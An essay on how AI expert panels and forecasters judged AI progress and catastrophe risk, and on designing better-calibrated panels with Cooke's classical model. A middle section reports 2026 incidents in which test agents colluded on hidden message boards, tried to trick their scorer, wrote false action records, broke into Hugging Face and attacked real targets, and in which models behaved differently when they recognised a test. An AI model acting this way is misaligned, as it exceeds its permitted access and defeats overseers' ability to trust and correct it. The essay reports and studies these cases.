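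| September 2021, AI100 | Robust generalisation will probably require combining logical and statistical reasoning | Models generalise much better, and some use logical tools | Too vague |
| February 2024, House of Lords committee | Existential risks almost certainly won't materialise within three years, and very probably not within ten | The deadlines are in 2027 and 2034 | Still open |
| January 2025, International AI Safety Report | Current AI systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control | None of those systems caused one | Right |
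| February 2026, forecast in Bengio and colleagues | An even chance that AI solves 55% of FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | AI reached 88% by July 2026 | Wrong |
| November 2026, AI100's third panel, in Smith | Scaling is running into limits on data and computing power | Too early to judge | Still open |

These 16 statements are not a random sample, so the totals don't measure how accurate the panels were overall. Only seven can be scored as right or wrong. Those seven give the panels a record on AI's capabilities, but none is about the probability of a catastrophe, the question that divides the panels most.

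The 2009 chairs called AI's progress "graceful," in contrast to the sudden advances that had alarmed biologists in 1975. That was a fair description at the time, and they also noted that real-world use was accelerating and that easy-to-use tools were reaching developers outside research. But steady progress was one of their reasons for feeling less urgency than the biologists had, and it was little indication of how long progress would stay steady.

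They anticipated malicious use better. Horvitz and Selman described malware that could learn about its victims over a long period and then do costly damage, perhaps in secret. They knew of no such case, yet they recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". A prediction that something might happen is hard to get wrong, but the advice was good. By contrast, the panel responded to loss of control, which also had no precedent, mainly with reassurance. This was probably because criminals were known to adopt new tools, whereas nobody had seen a machine resist its operators.

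The 2016 AI100 panel was too optimistic about self-driving vehicles and too pessimistic about general-purpose software, so neither hype nor excessive caution explains its record. It expected self-driving vehicles to make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete within 15 years. Five years later, Littman and colleagues acknowledged that the predicted rapid progress in driverless cars had not arrived. The panel also wrote that every AI application took years of specialised research, and that AI did not deliver life-changing products "as a bolt from the blue". By early 2026 a single model could write programs, answer expert-level science questions and make realistic pictures, and at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues.

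The second panel had better evidence. AI100 noted in 2021 that language models improved steadily as developers added data and made them larger, but it gave more weight to the widespread belief that major advances would need something else. It listed a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, as an open challenge with no target date. AI systems reached that level less than four years later. Another challenge on the list, an AI scientist capable of Nobel-worthy discoveries, had a target date of 2050.

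The International AI Safety Report's descriptions of AI became outdated even faster, as Bengio had warned in a last-minute note to the January 2025 edition. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes. They also reported that models had become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently during it, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. The writers' judgement that current systems could not cause a loss of control, which the table marks as right, now has weaker support because it depends partly on such tests.

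### The persuasion tournament's short-term questions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, and the answers to 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Both groups of forecasters expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the Olympiad.

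| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. They gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the other results 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times. All four results depend on the same improvement in language models, so multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, overstates the evidence. If the results amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1, which is still a reason to prefer the experts on AI's near-term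 capabilities.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. So their low expectations for AI did not come from a general reluctance to predict technical progress.

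Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the extended trend.

### Todd's review of recent forecasts

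The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, which partly excuses their error. The writer Benjamin Todd found the same error in more recent predictions (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

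Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters predicted. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters didn't expect AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, on METR's measure, until the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though validating the result could take several years. He had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

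Todd attributes some of his errors to misreading how test scores rise. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects it to keep rising by two points a year will predict 10% three years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

Todd judges company leaders rather generously. He writes that readers should have expected anything a leader promised in six months to take six to 18 months. Taking up to three times as long as promised is a considerable error for a government planning around the promise. Todd had also argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so faster progress supports his earlier case. But most of his evidence is published forecasts and test scores that anyone can check, and it agrees with the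 tournament's evidence.

Some cautious forecasts have held up. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Experts have predicted the slow pace of economic change much better than the fast pace of AI progress.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI gave outside researchers access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, summarised the findings under the same title.

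Greenblatt (2026) reports that over one week, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The motive that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions, though the ones the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. The investigators found no successful tampering with the original logs and few signs that agents were trying to deceive people as well as the scorer.

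OpenAI has also disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after the week the investigators studied. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* reports that Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found that its models had attacked real targets during security tests. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while another recognised it and stopped.

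These incidents were limited, and none was a catastrophe. They don't meet the International AI Safety Report's strict definition of loss of control, though they may have met the UN panel's looser one for a while. The 2009 panel doubted that a large-scale loss of control would happen, and a member could fairly say that nothing on that scale has happened.

The incidents, however, weaken one reason for the panel's confidence, which was that no mechanism was known. Investigators can now describe part of one from records. Agents given a task found that secret communication, false records and a break-in could help them complete it, although nobody had given them those aims. The 2016 AI100 panel reasoned that AI was not an imminent threat because no machine had self-sustaining long-term goals. In the July incident, agents passed their work on to others, so projects continued for longer than any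 single agent ran. A group of agents can therefore pursue an aim for days even if no individual agent does.

One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), thought the incident was far more serious than that. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that it felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover in which agents first gain control of an AI company. Nobody can check that impression. She also expected that within about six months the most advanced agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company, and readers can begin to check that prediction in early 2027.

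Some readers of her post were less surprised. One asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to other machines. Another thought "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for a system that was just trying very hard to finish its task. The agents were also doing hacking exercises, so they had the skills and the encouragement to break into software, and a model that schedules meetings might behave very differently. These are good reasons not to generalise too far, but they are less reassuring about the companies, because a leading developer had failed to take fairly obvious precautions.

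How much the incidents should change someone's estimate depends on what that person already believed, so two people may sensibly respond to the same event by very different amounts. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: agents organise against their instructions on a serious scale, people fail to stop them in time, and the damage is beyond repair. A sceptic who gives these steps chances of 1%, 10% and 10% puts the overall risk at one in 10,000. If the July attack persuades her to raise the first figure to 20%, her total rises 20-fold, to one in 500. A colleague who already put the first step at 90%, and agrees with her about the other two, would raise his total only from 0.9% to 1% even if the attack made him certain of the first step.

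The investigation provides little evidence about the second and third steps. Its agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the intrusion went, the facts that would best show how close the incident came to something worse. Companies also decide which cases to look for and disclose, so a growing number of published cases could mean that agents are misbehaving more often or that companies are searching harder.

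### Errors about pace and errors about risk

An expert who underestimated how quickly AI would improve did not necessarily underestimate its danger, depending on why she thought the danger was low. If a member of the 2009 panel was comfortable because very capable machines seemed a long way off, that reason no longer holds. Faster progress does not by itself refute a member who expected engineers to notice and correct dangerous behaviour, although the July incident is some evidence against that view.

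The tournament is the best available test of whether the two kinds of error are correlated. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. This is weak evidence, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may not carry over to judging whether people could control a superintelligent machine. But it is a reason not to treat a good short-term record as proof of good judgement about catastrophe.

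The experts have forecast AI benchmarks more accurately than the superforecasters. This only slightly favours the experts' median estimate of extinction risk from AI by 2100 (3%) over the superforecasters' (0.38%), because even the sceptics in the institute's later adversarial collaboration expected AI to surpass people at cognitive work by 2100. A sceptic who thinks this will probably happen but doubts it would lead to disaster need not change her estimate much if it happens 20 years earlier than she expected. She should change it more if she was counting on those years for researchers to learn how to control such systems.

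The people most worried about AI have also made mistakes about timing, mostly by expecting things too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI progressing to superintelligence within a few years, with serious dangers along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75%, which means a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. According to Todd, it put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. These comparisons don't test whether the scenario was right about the danger.

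Seventeen years have passed since the 2009 report without a catastrophe, but this does little to confirm a low estimate. The probability of 17 years without one would be about 98% if the annual risk were 0.1%, and about 84% if it were 1%, so the record favours the lower figure by a factor of less than 1.2. Even that overstates the evidence, because for most of the period AI systems were too weak to escape anyone's control. If systems that might be capable of it have existed for only a year, the factor is about 1.01.

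## How to design a better-calibrated panel

Panels could have avoided their vaguest statements by choosing a measure and a deadline before they began. A panel's organisers have to plan eight steps, in this order: word the question in the panel's charge, choose the members, collect private estimates, hold a discussion, collect estimates again, publish the spread of estimates, print minority views, and set dates for revision and scoring.

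*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which reviewed the options and ran experiments, found that the usual advice on almost all of these choices lacks empirical support. The case for each choice therefore rests partly on reasoning and on the mistakes of earlier panels.

### The charge and the members

A panel's charge should define the worst outcome and specify a time span, because otherwise members can agree on a sentence while thinking of different events. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that writing clear questions takes the most time and effort in most expert-forecasting projects. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend a trial run with one or two specialists to find ambiguous wording. Specialists who help write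 test questions can't answer them as panel members, which is a drawback in a small field.

A precise charge can still fail if the sponsor defines the catastrophe so narrowly that only extinction counts, or if the question suggests an extreme event to people who had never considered it. Asking about milder outcomes too, and asking for odds as well as percentages, would show how much the wording affects the answers.

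Organisers usually want a range of views on a panel, and *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes diverse groups as accepted best practice because members can share information and question one another's reasoning. But a diverse group of distinguished people may still forecast badly. Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields. About three-quarters did so poorly that a standard statistical test would reject the claim that they were well calibrated. Organisers should therefore test forecasting skill instead of inferring it from reputation.

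A panel need not be large. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, say that about six experts is a workable minimum and that going above 20 adds little. The greater danger is that organisers determine the answer by choosing the members. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration suggests this, since its two camps' estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Publishing the selection rule, how many people declined and the results for each group would at least let readers see how the choice of members could affect the answer. Bamber and colleagues, for example, reported that nine invited experts did not take part, five of them because they did not wish to.

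### Estimates before and after discussion

Members should write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. Collecting estimates privately reveals worried members who would not have spoken first. This takes little time, since even a long questionnaire took the ice-sheet experts about six to eight hours.

Panel members who answer privately can still misunderstand the questions, so they should discuss what the questions mean before answering and leave the discussion of likely answers until later. Bamber and colleagues had to drop two ice-sheet experts' answers because one had interpreted the physical processes differently from the questionnaire and the other had misread the starting values. Members also need a way to decline to answer. In an elicitation on flame retardants, experts complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know" (*Policy relevant Results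 from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*).

The traditional way to organise the later rounds is the Delphi method, which the 2015 study of biological attacks used. Between rounds, experts see summaries of the group's answers, usually without names, which limits the influence of loud or senior members. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* is among the works that criticise the method for forcing agreement, but the specialists in the 2015 study still disagreed widely at the end.

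The IDEA protocol is a newer version, named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Members study the question and give a private first estimate. They then discuss their evidence and reasons and give a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the results with a formula. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biology, explains that participants may agree on what words mean but do not try to reach consensus, and that their scores stay anonymous in both rounds.

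There is some evidence that this helps. The horizon scan cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using IDEA have also accurately predicted which research findings other scientists could reproduce. People who helped develop the protocol wrote that article, and researchers can soon check whether a finding replicates. None of this evidence shows that IDEA improves estimates of unprecedented catastrophes.

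Discussion may also change very little. The ice-sheet experts saw provisional results on their second day, and few changed any of their answers. The members of the persuasion tournament argued for months, and few of them changed their answers either. A second round is still worth an afternoon, because it separates disagreements caused by a misread question from those that remain after discussion. Discussion can also make a group less certain, as *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* found in a study of risks to New Zealand bays, and a panel should not treat that as a failure.

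IDEA usually combines experts' answers by averaging their low values, best guesses and high values separately. Cooke and colleagues point out that this can produce a range that no expert believes. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging gives a range of 5 to 6. Combining the two full distributions would spread the probability from 0 to 11. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* calls the evidence on averaging mixed but considers the method reasonable because it is simple. Averaging would be a bad choice for AI risk because experts tend to fall into two camps.

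### Cooke's classical model

IDEA and Delphi usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, the classical model, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In this model, experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts do not.

For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value and a 95% chance of being below the high value. If she is well calibrated, over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall below her low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

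Hanea and Nane set out the two scores that determine an expert's weight. For the calibration score, let M be the number of test questions, p₁ to p₄ the four expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), and s₁ to s₄ the shares that the expert actually got. The gap between them is

D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

D is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. This probability comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

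The information score rewards narrow ranges. Let r₁ to r₄ be the fractions of the whole plausible range that the four intervals cover. Then

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over the whole range scores zero for information. Organisers usually set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight.

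Suppose three experts answer ten test questions, each about a percentage between 0 and 100. The true answers are 12, 38, 42, 46, 48, 52, 54, 61, 68 and 88. Each expert gives the same three values for every question, which is unrealistic but makes the arithmetic easy to check.

| Expert | Low, middle and high values | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
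|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.828 | 0.226 | 0.187 | 46% |
| B | 35, 55, 75 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.395 | 0.552 | 0.218 | 53% |
| C | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.758 | 0.0032 | 1% |

Expert C is overconfident. Six of the ten true answers fell outside C's 90% ranges, when about one should have. C's gap is

D = 20 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] ≈ 15.0

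A perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time. C's ranges are a sixth as wide as A's, which gives C almost eight times A's information score. But C's calibration score is about 1/460 of A's, so C gets 1% of the weight instead of a third.

The weights change the combined answer. Suppose the panel then asks for the probability that some quantity will exceed a dangerous level, and expert A's distribution implies 10%, B's 6% and C's 0.1%. The combined probability is 5.4% with equal weights and 7.8% with Cooke's weights.

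The difference between A and B deserves less attention. B has the lower calibration score only because two true answers, 52 and 54, fell between A's and B's middle values. Hanea and Nane use a similar pair of experts, with scores of 0.83 (the highest possible with ten questions) and 0.39, to warn against calling one much better calibrated than the other.

### Whether performance weights work

Researchers usually can't check a panel's answers to its main questions, so they evaluate the weighting method on the test questions, whose answers are known. They calculate the weights from some of the test questions and see how well the weighted group answers the rest. Cooke and colleagues did this with 49 studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur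 about once in 5.5 million attempts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, had earlier found the same advantage in 26 of 33 studies.

The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights gave slightly better calibration on the reserved questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43.

Other researchers have been less convinced by performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found them ahead in nine of 14 older studies, which could easily be chance, and that Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40. Both tests removed one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke consider unfair because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and the weights are then tested on that same question. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, also asked whether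 the weights reward experts for honesty on each question. An expert could give nine ranges too wide to miss and one sure to miss, and her overall hit rate would look right. The information score discourages this but may not always prevent it.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two further objections to the early validation work. That work used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, and it judged them by calibration times information, which the method tries to increase. Reserving some questions for judging the weights deals with only the first objection.

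Cooke and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also measured how far the combined best guesses were from the truth, which isn't directly used to set the weights. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the best performance weights did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions, which any panel can do without test questions.

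Test questions are hard to write, and a panel needs many of them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions, which is about as many as busy experts will tolerate.

The questions also need to be fairly independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that if several answers depend on one cause, a single surprise can make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In simulations with strongly related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed under the usual score, when only 5% should have. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

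Correlation between questions would be a serious problem for an AI panel, because AI benchmark scores tend to rise together and an expert who misjudged one advance could get several questions wrong at once. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions would be worth only about 15 independent ones. An AI panel should mix questions about capabilities with questions about costs, accidents, regulation and adoption.

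Calleo also found that choosing the cut-off to maximise the group's score usually gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts. In the simulations, this did little or no better than equal weights on new questions, while weights without a cut-off did clearly better. A panel that governments have to trust therefore has another good reason not to let one or two people decide the result.

### The ice-sheet elicitation

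Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's model on a question that resembles the AI panels' in one important way, because nobody had ever watched a large ice sheet collapse. The team included Cooke himself and Michael Oppenheimer, who criticized the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range.

Twenty-two experts met in 2018, 13 in Washington and nine near London. They answered 16 test questions, then gave low, middle and high estimates of how much ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica would raise sea level by several dates. If the world warmed by 5 °C, the combined estimate for 2100 was 51 cm from the ice sheets alone, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. After adding the expansion of warmer water and other sources, the middle estimate of total sea-level rise was 111 cm and the upper estimate 238 cm.

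Eight of the 22 experts determined these figures, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. The rest received no weight because their calibration scores were below 0.01. The mathematically optimal cut-off would have left only two experts, but Bamber and colleagues chose a looser one to represent both workshops. This lowered the group's overall score only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480.

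The optimal weights were also unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them 560 times, each time leaving out a different set of three of the 16 test questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one recalculation, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. Experts with no weight still affected the result, because their answers helped set the range of plausible values.

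The exercise gave planners a usable number, which the models could not. The weighted experts put the chance of exceeding 238 cm at 5%. However, nobody will know before 2100 whether the experts who did well on the 16 test questions were also right about ice-sheet collapse.

### Whether skill carries over to AI catastrophe

Cooke's model relies on performance on test questions to predict performance on the real ones. Hanea and Nane accept this as a main assumption and say the two sets of questions should have the same format, because skill at one kind of task may not transfer to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

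The assumption is harder to defend for loss of control, which either happens or doesn't, while the usual form of the model deals with quantities such as metres of sea level. Hanea and Nane say a version for yes-or-no events exists but needs many more test questions and has had little use. The catastrophe may also lie beyond the range the experts describe. If its probability is 1%, the experts' 95th percentile doesn't directly describe it, and organisers have to guess the shape of the distribution beyond that point. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* found that sea-level projections depended considerably on how analysts filled in those tails.

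*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* argues that the conditions for good expert probabilities are hard to meet for any phenomenon that nobody has observed and whose causes are poorly understood. The AI evidence supports this, since forecasters' accuracy on the persuasion tournament's short-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of catastrophic risk.

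An AI panel could reasonably use performance weights for forecasts of capabilities, costs and accidents. For the probability of catastrophe, it should publish the unweighted estimates first and the weighted figure, if any, beside them. The dispute over weighting hardly matters if the two are close, but if they differ greatly, readers should know that the result depends on an untested assumption.

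### Publishing the spread and the dissent

Publishing every estimate requires only one table. Readers then don't have to rely on a pooling formula, and they can see whether one expert is unusually worried or the panel is divided. The main weakness is that advocates can quote the highest or lowest number. Members of a small panel may also be easy to identify, so the organisers should group the estimates into bands and omit names.

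A spread doesn't show why panelists disagree, so the panel should also print minority views with their arguments. The flame-retardant elicitation recorded a view even if only one person held it, and its report says that expert opinion is often more diverse than consensus documents suggest. That claim is based on practice, not measurement. The biosecurity board's split vote on bird flu is better evidence that printing reasons is useful, because readers could see which part of the dispute was factual.

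Permission to dissent, which advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* already have, is probably not enough. A panel could routinely ask each member whose estimate falls in the highest or lowest fifth to write a page giving their number, their reasons and the evidence that would change their mind. The other members could reply at the same length. Nobody would then have to risk seeming like a troublemaker by volunteering to dissent. The process would take some weeks, and a member with an employer or government to please might still write something bland.

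The last step, before the report appears, is to set dates for revising and scoring it. The 2009 AAAI panel apparently never reported again, so there is no record of whether its members shared the change of mood that Selman noticed in the field five years later. A scheduled review needs funding and a small permanent staff. Someone other than the panel should do the scoring. The review can fail if everyone passes a benchmark early or a company stops publishing the figures, so the panel should name a substitute measure for each indicator in advance.

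### The 2009 panel redesigned: a constructed example

The AAAI panel is a good case for trying the design because its members were well qualified and its charge was loose. Horvitz and Selman asked the panel about the timing of AI successes but set no time period. They also asked it to consider policies that might "constrain or bias the behaviors" of autonomous systems (AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*), but didn't say which failures such policies should prevent. The charge, indicators and estimates below are invented, but the indicators' outcomes are real.

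A redrafted charge could have read:

> Estimate the chance that AI systems act against their operators' wishes, nobody regains control of them within 30 days, and at least 10,000 people die as a result. Give separate estimates for the periods ending in 2019, 2034 and 2059. Each member will answer privately before the panel discusses the question, and again afterwards. Also consider lesser failures of control. Explain what evidence would change the estimates, and report again in 2014.

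The panel would also have forecast five nearer events, each with a deadline at the end of 2014.

| Indicator | Why it matters for control | Outcome by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats former champions of a television general-knowledge quiz | Tests breadth of knowledge | Yes, in 2011 |
| A program beats a professional at the board game Go, on a full board with no handicap | Tests planning | No (it happened in 2015) |
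| A company sells rides on public roads in cars with nobody at the wheel | Tests whether people will trust machines with dangerous tasks | No |
| A program solves a student programming-contest problem from its description in English | An intelligence explosion would need machines that write software | No |
| An official inquiry finds that automated trading helped cause a fall of over 5% in a major share index within an hour | Shows automated systems failing faster than people can react | Yes, in 2010 |

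Suppose a thorough sceptic had given these events chances of 10%, 5%, 5%, 2% and 10%. Her average Brier score would be 0.33, worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time. A colleague who gave 50%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 40% would score 0.13. Five questions are too few to rank two people reliably, and anyone choosing indicators now knows how they turned out, so these scores don't show how the real members would have done. But scores like these would have given the panel something to discuss in 2014. To calculate Cooke's weights, the panel would have needed a separate set of numerical questions, such as the error rate of the best speech-recognition system in the next official test.

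The results page would begin with the second-round estimates of the catastrophe, here from 20 members.

| Probability of the catastrophe | By 2019 | By 2034 | By 2059 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 14 members | 7 | 3 |
| 0.1% to just under 1% | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 1% to just under 5% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5% to just under 20% | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 20% or more | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The statements from each end would appear beneath it. The two most worried members might argue that machines able to improve their own design could advance too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes one at a time. They would lower their estimates if programs still couldn't write ordinary software by 2019. The three least worried might reply that nobody had described how a program would escape its operators and stay free, and that they would raise their estimates if a system ever deceived its operators to avoid being switched off.

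The real panel's phrases, "overall skepticism" and "low likelihood", would summarize the first column fairly but the third poorly, since 12 of the 20 members give at least 1% there and six give at least 5%. Horvitz and Selman had hoped for a final report as crisp and easy to digest as the one from the 1975 Asilomar meeting, and this page would have been shorter than the paragraphs they published.

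### Whether governments would accept it

Governments already use experts' numerical estimates on less political subjects. Colson and Cooke list the British government, the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security among the bodies that commissioned studies using Cooke's model. The World Health Organization used it to estimate how much illness comes from different foods. The WHO's task force chose it partly because its performance measures are transparent and reduce the effect of individual biases, according to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*.

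Those figures did not suggest that a leading industry might cause a catastrophe, so they are only modest grounds for optimism. More discouragingly, Cooke and colleagues note that the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted its experts' probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them. An AI panel would risk the same outcome if it published a probability of catastrophe but no forecasts that anyone could score.

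Line-by-line approval would also make the panel's estimates useless, since a median negotiated by diplomats no longer summarizes what the experts think. Under Cooke's "rational consensus", participants agree on how to combine the answers before they know the result, and then accept it. Governments could likewise approve the charge, the selection rule and the formula in advance and give up any say over the numbers, though some would refuse. This would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the UN panel's findings already need no government approval and the *International AI Safety Report* has published outside forecasts of AI progress.

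Companies or campaigners could exploit printed dissent. An AI company could copy the tobacco industry's methods by quoting only the three members who gave less than 0.1%, and a campaign for a ban could quote only the two who gave 20% or more. Printing how many members hold each dissenting view makes this harder, because an opponent of the company, for example, can answer that 17 of the 20 members disagreed.

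Leaving out a dissent also carries a risk, because it can leak, as Michael Osterholm's objections to the bird flu meeting did. No one seems to have compared how often opponents misuse printed and leaked dissents. But a panel that prints the dissent can at least print the majority's answer beside it.
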